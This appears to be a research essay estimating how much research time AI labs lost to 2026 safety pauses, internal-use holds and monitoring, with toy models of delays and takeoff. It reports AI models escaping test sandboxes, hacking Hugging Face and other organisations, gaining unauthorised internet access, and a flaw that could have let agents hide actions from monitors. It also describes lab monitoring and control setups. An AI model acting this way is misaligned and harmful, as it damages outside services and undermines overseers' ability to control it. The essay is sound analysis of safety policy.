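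So Astra's release was delayed by at least some time. If the delay began with the cyber finding, it lasted at most 27 days, because OpenAI hadn't launched the model by 7 August. If "several weeks" applies to the release as well as to the development, the delay was close to 27 days. An earlier pause in some of Astra's training, after the Hugging Face incident, could add roughly two weeks. The original launch date would show the actual delay, but OpenAI never published it.

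The same reasoning applies to the wait before internal use. The hold on Mythos Preview delayed Anthropic's researchers by about a day at most, and by less if engineers needed part of that day to connect the model to the company's tools. The maximum length of Astra's hold is harder to estimate. OpenAI says its experience using Astra internally shaped the safeguards it launched on 3 September, so at least some staff had the model before then. If OpenAI introduced the hold after 7 August and lifted it before the launch, the hold lasted less than 27 days. But OpenAI may have started parts of the new process earlier, in response to the Hugging Face incident. Staff may also have been using earlier versions of Astra, in which case the new rules would have interrupted their work instead of delaying its start.

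## How much research time did the safety pauses of 2026 cost?

The pauses of 2026 lasted far longer than the one-day hold on Mythos Preview, and several stopped training as well as use. They are the best evidence of how much research time is lost to a longer delay. But some overlapped, each stopped only part of a lab's work, and the labs gave few start dates, so adding up the days would be a poor measure of the time lost.

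| Lab and pause | What stopped | What continued | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Staff access to the model | Use of other models | Disclosed 20 July; length unknown |
| OpenAI, RL stop | RL training on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | One large run for a future version of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Start unknown; ended 28 August |
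| OpenAI, September pause | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Work with less capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | RL training and internal use of frontier models, from 1 October | From 28 September; no known end |
| Anthropic, summer pauses | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks; disclosed 31 August |
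| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had withdrawn a model from its own staff. The model was trained for long-running tasks, and while a limited group was using it, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

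An estimate of the internal-use delay would leave out this interruption if it covered only the time before the model was first used. The users had already waited for whatever tests came first, and then they lost access to the model. They probably lost less than its full value, because they could go back to older models.

The Hugging Face incident led to a much wider pause. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

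OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, the company hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Some of Astra's training stopped too, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

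The hold on the large run must have lasted more than two weeks, because OpenAI says it held such runs back for longer than the rest. It probably lasted no more than about 38 days, the time from 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the attack (date from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), to the restart. The delay could be shorter than the hold, because the run may not have been under way when the hold began. OpenAI called it "planned" in one post and said it had "restarted" it in another. If the run wasn't under way, the delay began only on the day it would otherwise have started.

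Other work resumed gradually. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra still had to be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so research on making models more capable was presumably delayed longest.

### The September pause

The next pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to 2 September, whereas TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives 20 September, citing OpenAI's incident report. An OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* supports the later date. It says the company resumed RL training and internal inference (running trained models to get their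 output) of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date may be a typo for 20 September.

This pause was shorter than the summer hold on the large run, but it probably disrupted research more. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally, so its researchers had to do much of their work without the company's best tools. The large run had resumed only 23 days before the pause began, and if it hadn't finished by then, it stopped a second time.

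OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the live internet. Before resuming, OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down, and barred internet access for frontier training.

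OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. A stricter condition for restarting, such as outside confirmation of each fix, could have lengthened the pause.

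On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. The customers' wait doesn't count as lost research time, because the decision was about release and OpenAI's staff could in principle go back to using frontier models three days later.

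### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Fortune reported that Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that ends a task and alerts a person when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

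The halt in cyber evaluations probably lost little research time, because these tests measure a model and don't improve it. The time lost to the pause in RL environments is harder to estimate. A model can't learn from a paused environment, but Anthropic could keep training in the others and may have been able to return to the risky ones later in the same run.

In the autumn, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent measures as first steps towards rules he wants written into law.

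Smaller-scale research continued. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) paraphrases a note in which Amodei says this research will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. By his account, the pauses cost some research time but less than the full length of the delay, which is too little to estimate the loss more exactly.

Outsiders can't easily check even that much. The sceptical techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the pause would have caused little delay.

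There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic said in the October prospectus for its stock market listing that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The sceptical blogger accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a company can truthfully report a delay to one stage of training even if it has plenty of other useful work for its chips.

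Two other reports describe delays to internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This kind of delay slows a lab's own research, but the length of this one is unknown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks to internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays". Because he was describing both together, the quote gives little indication of how much of the cost fell on research.

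Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, up from the one-day hold on Mythos Preview. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

The length of the delay depends on whether the rule also bars staff from using snapshots of a model saved during training. The 14 days begin when training ends, but Anthropic's staff have often used new models before then. If they may still do research with a nearly finished snapshot, they will only go without the final model's improvements over that snapshot for two weeks. If the rule bars snapshots too, the delay is longer than 14 days, because staff also lose that earlier access.

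### Days paused and progress lost

A complete stop in a lab's work delays its next model by about as long as the stop lasts, but none of these pauses was complete. Suppose Heron's maker stops its main RL run for two weeks, and its researchers spend the time preparing data and testing ideas for Heron's successor. Heron arrives two weeks late, but the successor may arrive only one week late, or not late at all if the lab would have been short of chips in those weeks anyway.

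Taking away a model that researchers use delays research less per day than stopping all research. The Straits Times reported that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If OpenAI gets a similar benefit, its researchers would still have made about half their usual progress in September without any AI help, so eleven days without it would have set them back five or six days. They still had weaker models, so the pause in internal use alone probably set them back less than that. But RL training had also stopped, and help from older models could not replace it.

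OpenAI's hold on the large run lasted at most about 38 days, and its September pause lasted 11. The two didn't overlap, so they total at most about 49 days between 21 July and 1 October. The two-week RL stop and most of the delay to Astra fell in the same weeks as the hold, so neither adds many days.

Forty-nine days is too high an estimate of the progress OpenAI lost. If it made no progress during the 11-day September pause, and the summer restrictions slowed progress by a quarter to a half, it lost about 20 to 30 days. These fractions are guesses. A quarter could be too high if the large run wasn't ready to start until August, and a half could be too low if most of OpenAI's other research depended on running code with frontier models. Even 30 days is only about a fifth of the five-month delay that would be meaningful on the narrower range of forecasts.

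The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic. The exact length of its summer pauses isn't known, its pretraining delay may not end until January, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the lost time its continuing research makes up for. If Anthropic begins pretraining after exactly six weeks, it will have lost less than 42 days of research time to that delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But that comparison is about Anthropic's position in the race, and a lab can lose a good part of its lead without delaying transformative AI much.

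Labs also lose research time when they move staff to safety work, and the length of a pause doesn't capture this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These people would otherwise be making models more capable. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the loss of research time will outlast the pause. The roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work from April onwards came from product teams, so their move probably slowed products more than research.

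Work done during a pause may also prevent a longer pause the following year. OpenAI would have needed more secure research environments eventually, and Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A fair estimate of the time lost would subtract any later delay this work avoids, though nobody can measure that yet.

### The continuing cost of monitoring

After the summer, OpenAI's research resumed under heavier monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

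OpenAI requires this for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After its 7 August finding about Astra's cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary research.

The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Research slows by less than 20% if only part of a lab's computing power goes to monitored inference. If half does, for example, the monitoring adds 10% to the lab's total computing needs. A year's work then takes about 36 days longer if the lab has no spare chips and all its work has to wait for computing power.

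That is more than the 20 to 30 days that OpenAI may have lost to its pauses, so a small but continuous slowdown could delay research more than the publicized pauses did. But the example is close to a worst case, because progress also depends on people and ideas, and monitoring takes up a smaller share of those than of computing power. The lab could also buy 10% more chips to compensate. OpenAI will probably find ways to monitor with less computing power, although more capable models may need closer monitoring, which would use more.

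The research time lost to tighter security is harder to quantify. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards took substantial engineering work and "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, so this isn't neutral evidence, but it is plausible. If a job needs internet access or shares a service with other jobs, a researcher may have to rebuild it before it can run at all. Each job has to be rebuilt only once, whereas monitoring adds overhead every time the job runs.

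### Did policy review cause the pauses?

OpenAI's September pause was a response to an incident. No scheduled test or approval step required it, and without the configuration error OpenAI would presumably have kept training. The two-week RL stop in the summer was similar.

The hold on the largest run has two causes. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyber abilities. The second is policy review in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its models over cyber concerns. OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August, so review can explain at most about 21 days of the hold. Work on the two problems overlapped, and either one alone might have delayed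 the run until 28 August.

Calling the time lost after an incident a "safety delay" can also be misleading. A company whose software has broken into other companies has to find and fix the fault, whether or not it has a safety team. Some of the lost weeks were therefore an ordinary consequence of the failure.

A lab that shortens its safety checks to speed up research could end up with a longer delay. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its internal monitoring had concentrated on deployed models and frontier RL runs and hadn't covered every research job that used tools. Extending the monitoring to all of those jobs would have used some computing power in the spring but could have saved weeks in the summer.

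Anthropic's autumn measures differ from the other cases in that, according to Amodei, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the pretraining delay. The delay would also have been hard to predict from Anthropic's written policy. Axios notes that the company once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. Nine months later, it delayed a model because its leaders had decided to require a higher standard.

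Forecasters estimating how much research time a lab's safety work will take should count incident pauses separately from scheduled review. A 14-day rule applies to each new frontier model, so its effect is fairly predictable, but incidents are much less regular. OpenAI had two large ones between July and September. That rate shouldn't be projected years ahead, because the company fixed the faults it found and its models are getting better at finding new ones. SmarterX quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If he is right, incident pauses and scheduled review will become harder to separate, because each failure will also raise the standard of evidence for the next model.

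## How does a delay before use slow the research that follows?

While a new model waits, the lab carries on with its old one and loses only the difference between them. Let *m*₀ be the lab's research speed multiplier with the old model and *m*₁ the multiplier with the new one. During a wait of *d* days, research moves at *m*₀ when it could have moved at *m*₁. The lab then reaches every later milestone

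*d* × (1 − *m*₀/*m*₁)

days later than it would have without the wait.

If Heron raises its lab's multiplier from 1.3 to 1.5, a 30-day wait before internal use sets the lab's research back 4 days. If Heron raised the multiplier from 3 to 10, the same wait would set it back 21 days. For a given wait, the setback depends only on the ratio between the old and new multipliers, so a step from 13 to 15 would also mean a 4-day setback, though a lab working at that speed gets ten times as much done in 4 days.

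### What changes the cost of a wait

A lab can shorten *d* by testing snapshots while the model is still training. It can also let some of its staff use the model early. If those staff produce half of the model's benefit, Heron's 30-day delay sets research back 2 days instead of 4. But the effect depends on which staff get early access. The exemption for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day rule does little to speed up the research that makes the next model more capable.

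Limits on computing power reduce the research time lost to a delay by keeping the two multipliers close together. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, half the work is waiting for experiments, so speeding up the other half fortyfold instead of fourfold raises the overall multiplier only from 1.6 to 1.95. Waiting 30 days for a model that provides this improvement would set research back about 5 days. If none of the work were waiting for experiments, the same delay would set research back 27 days.

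*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A lab that uses this much of its computing power for experiments probably can't turn all the extra ideas and code from a better model into progress.

A delay before use pushes back the whole period in which staff learn what a new model is good for. Their slow start therefore doesn't reduce the loss to research, but only makes it appear later. The exception is a model that the lab replaces before anyone has learned to use it properly.

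Tests can slow research further by taking up people and chips. If they use a tenth of the lab's research capacity, the multiplier during Heron's wait falls from 1.3 to 1.17, and the lab loses 6.6 days of progress over the 30 days instead of 4. If the lab couldn't use the old model either, and had no AI help for those 30 days, it would lose 10 days. OpenAI lost some of its AI help in this way during its September pause.

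The formula also assumes that the old model can do all of the new one's work, only more slowly. The old model may be unable to do some of it, such as writing practice environments hard enough for Heron's successor to learn from. That work stops for the whole wait, and if the rest of the project depends on it, the delay to the project approaches the full 30 days.

### A delay in every generation

Under a policy such as the 14-day rule, these setbacks add up. If each generation of models doubles the multiplier and every new model waits 30 days, each wait sets research back 15 days, and five waits set it back 75 days. With one-day waits, the total over five generations would be 2.5 days.

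In the table, a generation is the time from the day one model is fit for research to the day its successor is. Each generation requires research that would take people 960 days without AI.

| Generation | Multiplier before and after the new model is in use | No delay | One-day delay | 30-day delay | Increase from the 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 480 days | 480.5 days | 495 days | 3% |
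| 2 | 2 → 4 | 240 days | 240.5 days | 255 days | 6% |
| 3 | 4 → 8 | 120 days | 120.5 days | 135 days | 13% |
| 4 | 8 → 16 | 60 days | 60.5 days | 75 days | 25% |
| 5 | 16 → 32 | 30 days | 30.5 days | 45 days | 50% |
| Total | | 930 days | 932.5 days | 1,005 days | 8% |

The calculation assumes that waiting does not change the amount of research in each generation, though that amount could differ between generations without changing the 75 days. If researchers used the waiting time to think of a shortcut to the next model, the slowdown would be smaller.

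It also assumes that the delay is shorter than a generation, which stops being true just beyond the end of the table. In a sixth generation, the lab would finish the next model on the day it was allowed to start using the current one, and in a seventh it would finish the next model before anyone had used the current one. The time lost is then no longer half the delay, and the lab has several unused models waiting at once.

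### When progress is continuous

Labs also improve their models in small steps, with many snapshots between one named model and the next. In the limiting case progress is continuous. Let *A*(*t*) be the ability of the best AI at time *t*, on a scale where doubling *A* doubles the speed of research. If researchers can use only AI that is at least *d* months old, progress follows

d*A*/d*t* = *g* × *A*(*t* − *d*)

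where *g* is the growth rate without a delay. The speed of progress today depends on the AI of *d* months ago. Growth settles at a steady rate *r*, and putting *A* = *e*^(*rt*) into the equation gives

*r* = *g* × *e*^(−*rd*)

The rate *r* appears on both sides of the equation because slower growth makes the AI of *d* months ago less out of date, which reduces the effect of the delay.

Suppose *A* would double every four months without a delay. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles at that rate, though research speed may not double each time task length does.

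| Delay | Doubling time | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 20 months |
| One day | 4.02 months | 20.1 months |
| One month | 4.6 months | 23.2 months |
| Three months | 5.7 months | 28.7 months |
| Six months | 7.2 months | 35.8 months |

A 14-day delay gives about 4.3 months. Short delays like these lengthen each doubling by about 0.7 times the delay, compared with half the delay in the five-generation example. The slowdown is larger because every small improvement is now delayed, instead of one big improvement per doubling.

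These figures come from a toy model, not a published forecast. In the model, all progress depends on AI labour, so more chips and staff or better data contribute nothing of their own. It therefore overstates the effect of a delay for any lab where those things still matter. If AI labour accounted for only half of progress and the other half kept growing at its usual rate, a one-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about 4.3 months instead of 4.6.

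### Why a fixed delay matters more as research speeds up

In the continuous model, a one-month wait makes each doubling 16% longer if AI doubles every four months, which is the present pace, and 56% longer if it doubles every month. The effect is larger when AI improves faster because the month-old AI that researchers are allowed to use is then much further behind the best. Even a one-day wait would make each doubling about 2% longer if AI doubled every month, compared with about half a per cent at the present pace.

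A fixed delay also rules out an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Without a delay, the five-generation example would produce one if it continued indefinitely. Each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the total time (480 + 240 + 120 + ... days) never exceeds 960 days, and in theory the lab would get through infinitely many generations by then.

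With a 30-day delay, progress can't become infinite in a finite time. During any 30-day period, the lab can use only models trained before the period began. It has finitely many of those, each working at a finite speed, so it makes a finite amount of progress in that period and in every one after it. A one-day delay also rules out infinite growth, but progress could still be far too fast for anyone to follow.

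*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a delay into a fuller model of AI research. In the model, a better AI raises research productivity only after the lab has had time to evaluate it, build on it, and train and deploy a successor. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, that compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

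The reproduction number doesn't depend on the length of the delay, so a longer review can't by itself keep a lab below the threshold. It does limit the speed of growth above the threshold. However much research the lab does, the effect of a small improvement can grow in each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a number of 2 and a cycle of half a year, which is Burtsev's assumption, the effect can double at most twice a year. Adding a 14-day hold to that cycle would lower the limit by about 7%, and a one-day hold would lower it by about half a per cent.

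In Burtsev's model, a lasting restriction on what an AI may do can prevent self-amplifying progress, while a delay before the same uses can only slow it. Burtsev multiplies the possible gain from better AI by the share of it that survives evaluation, integration and deployment. If a review permanently barred an AI from some kinds of research, that share would fall, and the reproduction number could drop below 1.

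In Burtsev's model, AI can also advance dramatically during a single long delay. In the fastest scenario, it goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, slightly less than the half-year delay, so all the research in that period relies on AI that was still below the AGI threshold. The inputs are illustrative, and Burtsev doesn't offer the scenario as a forecast.

### Retraining as a similar cost

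Researchers had already studied another wait that recurs with every generation, the time it takes to train a new model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI could do all of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The AI would look for better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data, and these improvements would make the lab's AI better at research. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work.

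To weigh these effects, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing. Software was probably improving faster, which in their model means the feedback is strong enough to keep progress speeding up. The two main obstacles they named were training time and the limit that a fixed stock of chips puts on experiments. They set aside the possibility that labs would coordinate to slow down.

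Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, addresses the first obstacle. Its central guess is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training has to get faster too, or it will hold up the whole cycle. A lab can halve training time by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing power. That doubling doesn't make the model smarter, so the lab needs six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

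The effect is larger if progress would otherwise be explosive. If software had to double only once before the pace of progress doubled, retraining would mean it had to double twice.

Forethought also calculated the effect of retraining in a spreadsheet, starting with software progress about ten times faster than in 2025 and a training run of 100 days. Capabilities went to infinity in about five months without retraining and about sixteen months with it. Forethought treats infinity as a stand-in for whatever real limit comes first. When the initial run took 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it.

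The two methods differ mainly in how long training runs are when the fast period begins. If AI takes over research gradually, labs will have shortened their training runs along the way, and the 20% figure is more plausible. If the takeover is sudden, runs would still be long, as in the spreadsheet. Part of the threefold slowdown also comes from having less computing power for research, rather than from waiting. The version with retraining uses half of its computing power for training, while the other version uses all of it for research. A review needs far less computing power than training, so a review as long as a training run should slow progress less than in the spreadsheet.

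In one respect, however, a fixed review is a worse obstacle than a training run, because better software can't shorten it. Suppose a lab spends twelve months on software, then three months on training, then holds the model for 14 days. The hold is 3% of the cycle. If the lab gets eight times faster at everything except the hold, the other steps take less than two months in total, and the hold is about 20% of the cycle. A review that ended when the tests were done could shrink along with the other steps if AI ran most of the tests.

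Neither kind of wait applies to every improvement. Forethought points out that better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can help immediately, without retraining. They might also avoid a new review if the lab counts the result as the same model. A lab could then speed up its research a good deal during the 14 days by making better use of the model it already has.

### How much AI speeds up research now

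How much a delay slows research today depends on how much AI already speeds it up. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the earlier finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed staff and received internal data over about eleven weeks. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

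Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate has a wide range, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Chan and Huamani write that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause. But METR allowed that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger.

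Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster.

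Anthropic had been more cautious in July, when it judged that Opus 5 had not caused the sustained doubling of pace that its threshold requires. The two findings can both be right, because METR's data are more recent and the doubling it found covers every cause, whereas Anthropic's threshold counts only the part caused by AI. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase METR found, AI alone has made research about 1.5 times faster than a year ago.

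The figures from OpenAI measure how much its researchers use AI, not how much faster they work. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to Astra. If so, the chart shows how readily researchers take up a new model once a lab gives them access. But spending can rise fourfold without research speeding up, because a model costs more to run or because people give it work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

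Output figures have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that research as a whole became eight times faster. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks of AI research mostly test software engineering and leave out other work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

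METR's figure allows a rough estimate of how much a wait at Anthropic today would delay research. Suppose the company's pace doubled over the year in four equal steps, one for each major new model. Each model would then have made research about 19% faster. A 14-day wait for one of them would set research back about 2.2 days, and a one-day wait would set it back less than four hours. Using the ends of METR's range instead of a doubling, the 14-day wait would set research back between 0.9 and 3.4 days. Four 14-day waits in a year would set it back about nine days, assuming the doubling.

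Even nine days may be an overestimate, because AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. A single wait could still delay research by more than 2.2 days, since the steps are unlikely to be equal. If one model had produced the whole doubling, a 14-day wait for it would have delayed research by seven days.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

The examples with repeated delays assume that better AI leads to still better AI strongly enough to keep growth going. Cunningham and colleagues tested this assumption. They ask when progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer is the product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

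- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They take this to be about 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
- how much a better model adds to research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists for this number.
- how much better algorithms improve the next model. They estimate this at about 6.5, measuring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

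The missing number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. By their calculation, even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated is about 9% a point. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4.4% a point.

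But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the twofold rise had come entirely in the last five points, it would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The continuous model earlier in this section is exactly at the threshold, because its AI improves at a steady rate with no outside help. The five-generation example is well above it. If the actual feedback is still below the threshold, both overstate how much a recurring delay slows progress now, since much of the growth comes from chips and staff that don't wait for a safety review. They may become more realistic later, if AI does a larger share of the research.

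### Delaying takeoff or slowing it

Takeoff is the period in which AI does much of the research itself and progress speeds up as a result. A delay can postpone takeoff, slow it, or do both to different degrees. Suppose takeoff begins with the fourth of the five generations in the table. Without delays, it begins on day 840 and the last two generations take 90 days. With a 30-day delay in every generation, it begins on day 885 and the last two generations take 120 days. The delays make takeoff start about 5% later and last a third longer.

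Burtsev's scenarios show a similar pattern over longer periods. In his model, even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years. The effect of a small change in feedback strength accumulates, so it moves late dates much more than early ones. Recurring delays therefore affect a forecast for the first automated AI research worker less than a forecast for the systems those workers would build.

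A lab may also get back some of the time it loses during takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at and then stalls because the other parts haven't kept up. Suppose the last two generations in the table are such a spurt, and the lab can't make further progress until a new data centre opens on day 1,100. Without delays, the lab would finish the spurt on day 930 and wait 170 days for the data centre. With the 30-day delays, it would finish on day 1,005 and still wait 95 days, so the 75 lost days wouldn't delay later progress.

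The spurt might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and progress on the narrow abilities could speed up without faster progress on the broad ones. Delays inside a lab would then slow the takeoff but have little effect on when AI transforms the economy.

When a lab schedules its delays affects how much time it has to respond during takeoff. A second lab might have no recurring delays but stop all research for 75 days just before takeoff. It would begin takeoff on day 915 and complete the last two generations in 90 days, finishing on day 1,005, the same day as the first lab. The first lab would begin takeoff 30 days earlier, so its safety team would have 120 days to observe the new models, including 30 days to test each model before it could work on the next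 one. The second lab's team would have 90 days and no guaranteed time for tests, although it could use the 75-day pause to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

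## Does holding back public release slow AI research?

The lab's own researchers have had Heron since March and can keep using it while customers wait an extra six months. A late release can therefore affect research only indirectly, through money, chips, users and rivals.

### Why a lab can keep using a model it won't sell

Labs often hold a model back because of what outsiders might do with it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, points out that the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release. A few of a lab's many customers may be criminals, but the lab can vet and monitor its own staff. It can therefore judge a model too dangerous to sell and, without contradiction, still use it for research every day.

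Internal use has its own dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products whose risks come mainly from customers. A powerful AI model can do harm earlier, because thieves may steal it or employees may misuse it. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* adds that a lab's internal systems may be well ahead of public ones at AI research. A lab that shares these concerns may also restrict its own researchers' use of its models, as Anthropic does with its 14-day rule. That slows research, but the delay comes from the limit on internal use rather than from holding back public release.

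### When the government decides who waits

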